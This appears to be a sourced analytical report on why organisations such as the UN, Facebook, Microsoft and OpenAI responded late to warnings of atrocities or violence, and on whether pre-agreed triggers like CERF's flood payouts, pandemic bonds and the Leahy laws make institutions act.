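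The political-will explanation is most convincing for the period after the killing began. On 21 April, the Security Council cut the peacekeeping force to a minimum. The inquiry says everyone already knew about the massacres by then, so better early warning would not have changed what the Council knew.

### Darfur and Ethiopia

In 2003, Sudan's government and allied militias began attacking civilians in Darfur, a remote western region. *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat* (McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy, 2023) found that the UN had little or no presence there for the first six months. Mukesh Kapila, the UN's senior humanitarian official in Sudan, later described his understanding in mid-2003 as half-formed and patchy.

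When Kapila tried to alert some governments, he found that they already had extensive intelligence about destroyed villages. But they were giving priority to peace talks between northern and southern Sudan, and repeatedly told him "not to rock the boat". This is much better evidence of a lack of political will than anything in the January cable, because these governments had the facts.

UN departments also disagreed about Darfur. The humanitarian office described it as a political crisis that needed an urgent response, while the political department treated the violence as ordinary tribal fighting. Britain and the US used the political department's description to justify concentrating on Sudan's north–south talks instead of Darfur.

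In March 2004, a few weeks before the tenth anniversary of the Rwandan genocide, Kapila told the media that "the only difference between Rwanda and Darfur is the numbers involved". Press interest rose sharply, especially in the US. The persuasion explanation fits this part of the story well, since Kapila made a comparison his audience understood at a time when they were listening. But the greater attention still didn't produce an effective response.

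When war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, the UN already had a joint office that specialised in warning of atrocities. On 12 November, its advisers described ethnic profiling and attacks as "a dangerous trajectory that heightens the risk of genocide" and other atrocities. The Security Council discussed Ethiopia under "any other business" that November and December, and issued a press statement in April 2021. McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that the warning was good but the political will to act on it was missing.

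A lack of will is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is largely the lack of action itself. The advisers' statement also came after the fighting had begun, although UN human rights officials had been reporting tensions since 2018. To settle this, we would need to know who in each government read the warnings, whether they believed them, and what they thought they could do.

The UN's response to Côte d'Ivoire ten years earlier was much stronger. In December 2010, after President Laurent Gbagbo had refused to accept his election defeat, UN advisers warned of reports that his opponents' homes had been marked to show the occupants' ethnicity. The secretary-general asked for 2,000 more peacekeepers, and the Security Council agreed. The council later authorised the mission to use force to protect civilians, after pressure from West African governments and the African Union.

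The request in Côte d'Ivoire was specific, and the UN already had a mission there that could carry it out. In Ethiopia, the UN had no such mission, and the government was hostile to outside involvement. Having a feasible action available may have mattered as much as having a clear warning, though two cases are too few to separate these factors from each country's politics.

McLoughlin and colleagues also cite research by Alex Bellamy and Edward Luck, who found ample warning before the failures they studied and less information before the successes. This pattern suggests that the UN doesn't lack information, though hindsight could also produce it. After a genocide, investigators search the archives for every document that hinted at it, but few people do this for a crisis that ended peacefully.

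### How organisations lose warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of how an organisation can have the right information and still be surprised. It examines Japan's attack on the US fleet in December 1941. American officials had many signs that Japan was preparing for war, which Wohlstetter called signals, but they also had a mass of irrelevant and misleading information, which she called noise. Much of the noise pointed to targets other than Hawaii. The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack.

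UN officials noticed Dallaire's cable but had no procedure for judging whether it pointed to genocide, so they treated it mainly as a question about the mandate. Riza replied within hours, and McLoughlin and colleagues report that officials hastily called a meeting about it. This quick response makes information overload a poor explanation, although Annan and Riza later said that they had received too much information to realise the cable's significance, according to *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*.

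The separation between UN departments did more harm. The UN published Ndiaye's report on the killing of Tutsi, but it did not reach the people planning the mission because the human rights staff in Geneva, who produced it, did not share their work with the departments in New York. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered how many troops he needed if he had known about the report.

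Analysts may also have too little time. A 2006 UN review found that officers in the political department spent about 90 minutes a day on monitoring and research. Most covered five countries, which left about 18 minutes a day for each country. The secretary-general then asked for 96 more posts, and member states approved 49.

More warnings can make overload worse. US intelligence agencies had produced a quarterly list of countries at risk of atrocities since 1999, but some officials the US task force consulted had never heard of it. Those who knew the list said they rarely learned anything new from it. The task force thought such a list was useful only if it led to detailed analysis and a decision about what to do.

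Some officials engage in motivated disbelief, rejecting or avoiding evidence because accepting it would force them into an unwelcome choice. Some would rather not receive a warning at all, because doing nothing is harder to defend once they have received one. The task force found that parts of the US government "actively resist learning" about the risk of atrocities.

The UN's response to the January cable may be an example. UN headquarters told Dallaire and Booh Booh to assume that President Habyarimana knew nothing about the militia's activities, even though Dallaire had complained to him only a week earlier about weapons going to his supporters. The assumption may have been a diplomatic way to open the conversation, but it also let the UN avoid treating its main partner in the peace process as a suspect.

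People who give warnings can suffer for it. De Franco says that analysts may have to risk their careers to make a bold claim, and that an organisation with a legalistic culture will discourage words such as "genocide". There is less evidence of actual punishment, because people who stay silent leave few records. But when the peacekeepers asked Turatsinze for his lists, he replied, "Where is my security?" His case shows how an organisation can lose information by failing to protect a source.

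### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Leaders may stop listening to someone who has been wrong before. Woocher lists the fear of "crying wolf" among the main difficulties in deciding when to warn. The US task force adds that people responsible for warnings have a reason to issue too many, because others will blame them for any disaster they miss. Their audience then finds the warnings easier to ignore.

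This effect is hard to measure for mass killing because the event is so rare. Tornado warnings are far more common, and about three-quarters of those in the US are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12–29% more deaths.

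JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, so many may not have noticed the false alarms.

The two studies suggest that false alarms can weaken people's response to later warnings, but less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. Neither study settles the question. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, the outcomes that matter most, but had to infer that people had stopped responding. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but people don't always do what they say in surveys.

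An experiment found that people may even be too tolerant of false alarms. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much people would pay for warnings of varying accuracy. When the danger was unlikely, participants did not reduce their offers enough as false alarms became more costly. They seemed to treat false alarms and misses as the same kind of error. But the experiment did not test whether people lose trust in a warning system after it has been wrong.

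Company executives could react more strongly to false alarms than the public does to false tornado warnings, because they would hear from the same few analysts each time and remember who had cost them a contract. This is only a guess, but it gives a provider good reason to keep its early responses mild, because a false alarm that leads to a week of closer monitoring will annoy far fewer people than one that ends a contract.

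### Which failures could a trigger fix?

A trigger could help most with warnings that stall inside an organisation. If the UN had required staff to send any report of a plan to exterminate a group to the Security Council within a day, the Council would have seen the January cable regardless of what officials thought of the informant. A provider could likewise require staff to send evidence that a customer is listing members of a minority straight to a named executive. This would also make it harder for leaders to avoid learning of such evidence.

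With a trigger, the company also decides in advance what it will do. An analyst then only has to show that the condition is met, and doesn't have to persuade an executive to give up a valuable customer. This makes it less risky to report bad news. If the first step is small, the condition can be modest too, so an informant's uncertain story could be enough to start an investigation.

A company that sets triggers could limit the damage from false alarms by estimating beforehand how many to expect. At the 14% precision in the earlier example of 1,000 government customers, about six in seven alarms would be false. Executives who knew this would have less reason to lose faith in the system after three false alarms.

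But a trigger can't supply missing evidence or establish whether an informant is honest. The UN had almost nobody in Darfur when the killing started, and a provider similarly has little view of how an air-gapped copy of its model is used. Someone still has to judge whether the trigger's condition is met, and a reluctant leader can avoid acting by deciding that it isn't. In Rwanda, Dallaire and his superiors disagreed for weeks about whether the mandate allowed him to seize weapons.

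A trigger can't create political will either. Even if a rule had required the Security Council to hold a formal debate on Ethiopia, the Council could still have done nothing afterwards. At most, a trigger makes leaders record that they overrode it, so others can see that the leaders received the warning and chose not to take the required step.

A company may also make things worse by acting on its trigger. The UN did respond to the January cable by confronting the president and his party, and the party reportedly distributed its weapons faster. If a provider's first step is to question a ministry about suspicious requests, the ministry may move the work to another model before anyone has saved the evidence.

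## Why do technology companies act late?

A company can act on a warning more easily than the UN Security Council can, because no government can veto its decision to close an account. Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI still acted late. Facebook banned Myanmar's top general almost six years after activists say they first warned the company about hate speech there. Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence of abuse by the Israeli military, but four months later it cut off some of its services to one of the military's units. OpenAI closed the account of a user who had described gun violence, but contacted the police only after she had killed eight people.

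### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook spread quickly through Myanmar (Burma) after 2013, when foreign phone companies entered the market and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Facebook was the only site many people used. Buddhist nationalists used it to stir up hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority.

Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) uses interviews, emails and messages to trace the warnings. Myanmar digital rights activists give their own account in *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022). The table combines the two accounts.

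| Date | Warning | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, a digital rights activist, briefed policy executives at two conferences | The activists say it never answered their follow-up emails |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker, met the vice-president for communications and public policy | He referred her to other staff, none of whom, she says, could deal with the problem |
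| July 2014 | Myanmar's government sought help after a false rumour of rape set off riots in which two people died | It offered to check posts that officials emailed, but they had to translate the posts into English |
| March and May 2015 | Matt Schissler, a researcher, and David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, gave talks at its headquarters | It had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers that year, for 7.3 million users |
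| September 2017 | Victoire Rio, who worked at a technology hub in Yangon, warned that a campaign on Facebook's Messenger could trigger violence across the country | The activists say it barely replied |

The activists have an interest in making their warnings look clear, but Reuters saw emails and messages that confirm some of these contacts. Some of the warnings were specific. In 2014, activists showed Facebook a page with a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims" in its title, and the company removed it. The next year, according to the activists, a Facebook employee asked Schissler whether a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes.

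Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages in late 2016 and again in 2017, and about 700,000 people fled. In August 2018, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. In November, Facebook admitted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence (Warofka, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, 2018). By that November, it had hired 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

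It is much harder to say how many lives faster action would have saved. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook paid for but did not edit, links posts to violence, though it says nobody fully understands the relationship. The army also had its own reasons for attacking the Rohingya.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance and that its work with the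 unit concerned cybersecurity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | The unit's commander meets Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive |
| 2024 | Microsoft employees found the protest group No Azure for Apartheid |
| 15 May 2025 | Microsoft says two reviews found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza |
| July 2025 | Sixty investors ask the company to examine how it oversees customers who misuse AI |
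| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian and its partners publish their investigation |
| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft opens a formal review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft disables some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services |
| May 2026 | Microsoft announces that the head of its Israeli office is leaving |
| June 2026 | Microsoft reports that the review is complete and its findings are unchanged |

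Microsoft took 50 days from the story's publication to disable the services, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the reporters' questions, so the data's destination remains unconfirmed.

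Israeli officials told local news outlets that Unit 8200 had backed up its data and lost no operational capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). They had an obvious reason to play down the damage. But the Israeli military also held hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them, according to SecurityWeek.

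The review established less than one might expect from its length. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, which supports parts of the Guardian's story. Microsoft still cannot say what the stored files contained, because investigators never opened them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the summary also omits the departures from the Israeli office.

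Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links those departures to a separate inquiry into whether the office had told headquarters how the defence ministry was using Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on that report. Globes also says Israeli defence units had by then moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. The ministry still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

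### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI and the families suing it agree that the company flagged the account in June 2025 and banned it without telling the police. Bond reports that, according to one lawsuit, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The Decoder reported that about a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police and that management decided against it. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released her name. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman confirming that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

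The two sides disagree about what the investigators advised and who overruled them. The September 2026 complaints allege that the investigators saw a credible threat to real people and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. The complaints name Lehane or someone under him as the decision-maker only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon.

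OpenAI's threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. This made an early referral unlikely, because a user who is months away from an attack may pose a credible risk but not an imminent one. In February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that mental health and law enforcement experts had helped it relax this test. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

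OpenAI began this work several months before it wrote the letter, so the change may have started before the shooting. In the letter, OpenAI does not mention trying to apply the new criteria to accounts that reviewers had already closed. A provider that lowers a threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, since some of those customers may still be planning an attack.

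### Growth and sales

Microsoft had money at stake in Israel. In internal documents from 2023, it estimated that its work with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and called the relationship "an incredibly powerful brand moment". Globes reports that Microsoft chose Alon Haimovich to run the Israeli office partly because he was good at selling to governments. When the company announced his departure, it still praised the office as one of the fastest-growing in its group, according to The National (2026).

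The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) that organisations often hope for one kind of behaviour but reward another, and that employees do what is rewarded. Microsoft may have hoped that its Israeli staff would report misuse, but a sales office has little reason to ask its biggest customer what is in its audio files.

Money is a weaker explanation for Facebook's delay in Myanmar. Reuters reports that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. A hundred of them would have cost at most $1.2 million a year in wages, less than 0.01% of Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion. The activists say that some of the fixes they asked for were as cheap as changing a word in the reporting form, and Facebook didn't make those either. Yet the company found staff to expand in Myanmar, where it launched a publishing programme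 and a free basic internet service in 2016.

OpenAI earned almost nothing from a single ChatGPT user, and it closed her account. The plaintiffs allege that its executives were protecting the company's image. OpenAI denies this. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, makes a broader criticism that applies regardless of who made the decision. He told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

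### Who had the power to decide?

The activists repeatedly asked Facebook for a contact who knew Burmese and could make decisions on the spot. They never got one, and spent years talking to people who could not give them what they asked for. The activists say that the vice-president Callan met in 2013 passed her to a team that worked on bullying. That team helped translate Facebook's reporting form into Burmese by the end of 2014, but the company had almost nobody who could read the reports. Facebook managed Myanmar from Australia, so reports sent in the evening waited until staff there woke up.

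In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear too. An office differs from a laboratory full of strangers, but an employee can just as easily assume that a colleague has passed on a warning.

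If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI's investigators and lawyers both reported to him, and they reached a decision. In that case, the result came from a demanding threshold for acting, not because nobody was responsible for the warning, and a clearer chain of command would not have changed it.

### How companies get used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how engineers found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

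Facebook's staff seem to have become similarly used to hate speech in Myanmar. When local groups reported a post, Facebook usually removed that copy and left the duplicates. The activists say the company became complacent once the 2015 election had passed safely. By then it had made real improvements, including rules in Burmese, a reporting form and a few partner groups, but none of them prepared it for the violence of 2016 and 2017.

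In OpenAI's defence, Kwon insisted that the people who handle these cases care deeply about safety. That may well be true, and Vaughan's explanation is also consistent with it. A team that reads violent fantasies every day will learn that most come to nothing, and that experience can make a real plan look like another fantasy. It is unknown whether this happened in June 2025.

### Asking for proof before looking harder

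On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. They didn't have the data to prove it, and managers decided to launch. A warning is most useful before anyone has proof, so an organisation that insists on proof will often reject its best warnings.

Microsoft did investigate before the Guardian's story. Its May 2025 reviews included interviews with dozens of employees, but Microsoft acknowledged that the reviews did not cover the defence ministry's own servers or the ministry's cloud contracts with other companies. Microsoft still concluded that it had kept to its human rights commitments, when it would have been more accurate to say that it didn't know.

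Those interviews had another weakness. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) argues that the first inquiry cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Nobody has publicly shown that any employee lied. Still, a company that suspects that one of its offices is too close to a customer should not rely on that office's account of the customer.

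Facebook asked for proof one post at a time. In one case, activists complained for six weeks about a photograph of an aid worker captioned "a traitor to the nation". Facebook had rejected their report because they had reported the photograph and not the words above it. Staff who judge single posts can't easily recognise an organised campaign, which is what the activists were warning about.

### Privacy promises and local knowledge

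Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files in an investigation like this one. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said some of the newspaper's sources "had information we could not access". This privacy commitment was therefore part of why journalists found the problem first.

Not seeing customers' files can't be the whole reason, because the evidence in the second review came from business records. Unit 8200 had reportedly stored calls on Azure since 2022, so some of those records must have existed when Microsoft cleared itself in May 2025. By August, however, the Guardian had told Microsoft which unit to look at, what it was storing and in which country, while the earlier reviewers had a much vaguer question to answer.

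Some of Microsoft's staff probably knew more than the records showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives in the Israeli office weren't supposed to know what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Unit 8200 had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Some of the engineers on the project had served in the unit.

The law may also bar employees from sharing what they know. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company is changing how it oversees staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. A clearance can let an engineer see what a military customer is doing but forbid the engineer to tell headquarters. Vaughan calls it "structural secrecy" when an organisation's own divisions and rules keep information from the people who need it.

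Facebook had no staff in Myanmar. When a post urged readers to kill every Muslim they saw, Facebook's software translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company relied instead on volunteers, one of whom told BSR that "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us".

Opening a local office would have been a risky remedy. Some of the people BSR interviewed feared that the government would threaten local employees or seize equipment to get its way, and BSR doubted that Facebook could have banned the generals if it had had staff in the country. A provider needs people who know a country well, but they don't all have to live there, and they shouldn't work for the team that sells to its government.

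### Fear of setting a precedent

BSR noted that hiring local staff for Myanmar could lead people to expect the same in more than 150 other countries. A hundred reviewers in each of 150 countries would cost up to $180 million a year in wages at Kuala Lumpur rates, or about 1% of Facebook's 2017 profit. Facebook could still afford that, but it is far more than the $1.2 million that Myanmar alone would have needed. The activists also say Facebook refused to act on several serious reports because it feared that a stricter rule would restrict free speech elsewhere.

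*Precedent* (1987), by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, analyses this dilemma. Someone who expects a decision to bind them later has to consider every case it might cover, so they may not choose the best answer to the current one. Companies can ease the problem by stating the grounds for an exception. BSR suggested that Facebook invest most where the danger to people was severe, Facebook's market share was large and it had leverage. Myanmar would have met the first two criteria, while most of the 150 countries would not.

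Microsoft's restriction was also narrow. It cut off certain services to one unit of the Israeli military and kept the rest of its business with the military. Berger asks whether a company that objects to mass surveillance on its cloud should also object when the same agency uses Word or Excel. Executives who can't answer that question may delay the first restriction, even when the case for it is strong.

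### The companies' defence

Facebook can fairly say that moderating posts in Myanmar was hard. Myanmar was the only country with a large online population that had not adopted Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, so automated systems struggled to read Burmese posts. Facebook had also given people a new freedom to criticise officials and organise peaceful protests, and the government could use vague laws to prosecute them for what they wrote. Removing too many posts could have silenced the people Facebook meant to protect.

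But Facebook made quick progress once it tried. In late 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user had reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, the figure was 63%. This rise suggests that the technical obstacles were not the main reason for the delay, although it doesn't show how much hate speech Facebook missed, and the activists still considered its enforcement inadequate in 2022. Facebook couldn't use privacy as an excuse either, since many of the worst posts were public. Its policy director for the region told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

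Microsoft has a better defence. If it opened a ministry's files because of a newspaper story, hospitals and banks could reasonably wonder when it might open theirs. Its privacy promise to customers also limits what a hostile government could learn by pressuring the company. Once Microsoft had evidence, it acted against the Israeli military, a valuable customer, in wartime. No other US technology company was known to have done so since the war in Gaza began.

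OpenAI faced the greatest uncertainty of the three, because it was trying to predict what one person would do. It also had to consider the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Suppose one in 500 users who write about violence as this one did will go on to attack someone. Referring them all to the police would mean that, for each attacker, officers were also sent to 499 people who would never have hurt anybody, some of them teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. Outsiders can't judge the old threshold fairly without knowing how many similar accounts the reviewers saw and what became of those users.

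That uncertainty matters much less for a milder step, such as watching for a new account from someone OpenAI had just banned for violent content. OpenAI had a system for this, but it missed her second account.

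## Do rules agreed in advance make institutions act?

Aid agencies, lenders, governments and banks already work under triggers agreed in advance. Some have led to payments within days. Others have let officials avoid a decision for years, or have produced millions of reports that hardly anyone reads. The record of these triggers is some of the best evidence on whether an AI provider would keep a promise to act when a valuable customer is involved.

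### Paying before the flood

Relief money usually arrives after a flood. In 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) tried paying out based on a forecast along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. According to the Center for Global Development, the trigger had two stages. Agencies would start preparing ten days before a flood of a size expected once in five years, and households would get cash five days before the peak.

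The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* reports that UN agency heads in Bangladesh endorsed the plan on 25 June and the UN's emergency relief coordinator approved it in advance the next day. On 4 July, the forecast met the first condition and money went to the agencies automatically. The second condition was met on 11 July, when the government's flood centre predicted that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger mark, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. Within five days, the World Food Programme had sent cash to almost 23,000 households.

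Each household received 4,500 taka ($53), enough for about two weeks of food, so the transfers to these households cost about $1.2 million. The money arrived 100 days sooner than the programme's help after the 2019 floods, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. The whole pilot, which included help from other UN agencies, reached 321,715 people instead of the planned 390,000 (Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*).

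The University of Oxford's *Presentation of interim findings* reports that people who received the cash were more likely to evacuate their families and animals. They also lost fewer possessions, borrowed less, ate more and recovered sooner. Poor families would probably eat better after receiving cash at any time, but it can only help them move their cattle to safety if it arrives before the flood.

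After 26 June, CERF would have paid unless somebody persuaded it not to, whereas normally somebody has to persuade a fund to pay. The pilot worked in unusually good conditions. Poole points out that Bangladesh was politically stable and that agencies there had already tested triggers. CERF and its partners considered a similar pilot in South Sudan but found that the forecasts were too poor. Forecasts of mass killing are poorer still, and people can't settle disagreements about them with a physical measurement such as a river's water level.

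### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank also tried to arrange emergency money in advance. In July 2017, it sold $320 million of bonds. If an epidemic met certain conditions, investors would lose some of their money, which would go to poor countries. Until then, they collected high interest, about $25 million a year above the benchmark rate, based on the rates given in Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*.

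The conditions covered an outbreak's size, its spread and how fast cases were growing in poor countries. Even specialists found them hard to follow. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?* needed three rounds of corrections and clarifications within a week in March 2020.

The bonds' official start date for Covid-19 was 31 December 2019. In mid-April 2020, the growth condition was still holding up payment. On 17 April, AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculations, reported that the outbreak had met every condition. It had done so by 31 March, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. On 27 April, 118 days after the official start, the World Bank (2020) allocated $195.84 million from the bonds and related contracts to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

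ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* reports that many poor countries could not get enough tests to prove they had cases. When the outbreak finally met the conditions for a payout, the poorest countries accounted for only 0.62% of the world's reported cases. That low share could have reflected few infections or few tests, and the formula could not distinguish between them.

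The bonds did what the contract required. Investors would presumably have wanted even more interest for looser conditions. Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm held some of the bonds, said the transaction "worked well" for investors but failed to provide fast funding. The World Bank later shelved a second sale, according to Radio Jamaica News' *World Bank shelves plan for second sale of pandemic bonds*.

CERF and the World Bank both tied payment to outside measurements. CERF paid based on a forecast, whereas the World Bank had to wait for a count of people already ill. An automatic rule can still be slow if its condition can't be met until people have been harmed.

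### Coups, genocide and the cost of a word

Some triggers depend on an official saying that something has happened. In the mid-1980s, Congress worried about a coup in El Salvador and banned aid to its government if the army deposed the elected president. Congress then extended the ban to other countries. The law now restricts aid to a government if the military has overthrown a "duly elected" leader or played a decisive part in the overthrow, but it does not define "duly elected" (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

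On 3 July 2013, Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected the year before. Later that month, the Obama administration announced that it would not determine whether this was a coup. *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster* (Jahangiri and Aziz, 2013) explains that this allowed the administration to keep sending Egypt $1.5 billion a year, more than any country except Israel received. The aid was tied to Egypt's peace treaty with Israel, and much of it went to American arms companies. *Egypt in Crisis* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) adds that the US had just helped to restart talks between Israel and the Palestinians. The administration did hold back some weapons that October, but it did so by choice and not because of the ban on aid after a coup.

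The US was more willing to use the word "coup" elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service (2019) lists Mauritania, Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Thailand as countries where the US applied the aid ban after coups between 2008 and 2014. The US had less at stake in each of these countries than in Egypt.

Until fiscal year 2023, the clause contained no waiver. An official who called Morsi's removal a coup would have had to cut off the aid, so the easiest way to keep paying was to say nothing. Congress then added a waiver to "improve consistency and transparency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023). Officials can now call an event a coup and still send aid. But they can still say nothing, because the clause sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup took place.

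American officials had avoided the word "genocide" for a similar reason during the killing in Rwanda. On 1 May 1994, Pentagon staff wrote in a discussion paper that a genocide finding could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". On 10 June, a State Department spokeswoman would speak only of "acts of genocide". When a reporter asked how many acts of genocide make a genocide, she said she was not in a position to answer.

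The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide, but it does not say who must identify a genocide while it is happening, how quickly they must do so, or exactly what should follow. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk, so officials do not escape that duty by avoiding the word "genocide".

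In September 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that genocide had taken place in Darfur, but that "no new action is dictated by this determination". The officials who avoided the word in 1994 may therefore have feared a commitment that it did not create. Or they may have had no intention of sending troops and found it easier to argue about the word than to say so.

### The Leahy laws

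US vetting of foreign soldiers and police is a closer comparison for an AI provider. The Leahy laws, which date from 1996, bar the US government from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if the government has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. Other units in the same country can still receive aid. The laws do not cover weapons that a country buys with its own money.

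Charles Blaha ran the State Department office that leads this vetting. In Just Security's *Israel and the Leahy Law*, he writes that the office handled about 200,000 cases a year and that no decision to bar a unit went above his level. The standard of evidence is deliberately low, below what would stand up in court, because victims are hard to reach and governments hide what their forces do.

The State Department usually vets units before they receive aid, so a delay in vetting holds the aid back. But Israel, Egypt, Jordan and Ukraine receive some aid in bulk, before anyone knows which units will get it. For that aid, the department has to give these governments lists of barred units, and a delay in barring a unit lets the aid through. By February 2025, the department had barred 11 units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel, according to *State Can Improve Response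 to Allegations of Civilians Harmed* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Blaha says that American officials follow a separate process for Israel. They must first ask the Israeli government about an allegation, and the answer can take three months. Only the deputy secretary of state can then bar a unit from receiving aid. For other countries, one official's objection could be enough to hold up aid, a former State Department official said in Truthout's *State Department Office Finds Hundreds of Possible Israeli Rights Violations*.

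In 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken found that four Israeli units had committed gross violations but that Israel had done enough to address them. In one case, a soldier or officer responsible for an unlawful killing had received three months of community service. Soldiers in a fifth unit, the Netzah Yehuda battalion, had left a 78-year-old American bound and gagged at a building site, where he died. The battalion remained eligible while the two governments discussed what Israel should do.

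The State Department maintained that it treated Israel like any other country. Comparing the number of barred units across countries cannot disprove that, because countries differ in how many abuses their forces commit and how well they punish them. But a shortage of allegations does not explain why no Israeli units were barred. The department's inspector general reportedly found many hundreds of possible violations by Israeli forces that would take years to review, according to *Letter to Rubio on State OIG Leahy Report* (2025) from Senator Van Hollen's office.

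The unevenness goes beyond Israel. *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* (Keith and Uppal, 2025) counted 113 units that the State Department had publicly named, although former officials say that it considers thousands ineligible. Local police stations in Central America and the Caribbean are often on the list. When officials cannot agree on a unit, they may suspend it without formally rejecting it, which stops the aid but keeps the unit off the list.

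Units can also change their names. After reports of killings by a Salvadoran police unit in 2017, US aid reportedly continued until El Salvador disbanded the unit the next year. Several of its officers moved to a new unit, which later received US support.

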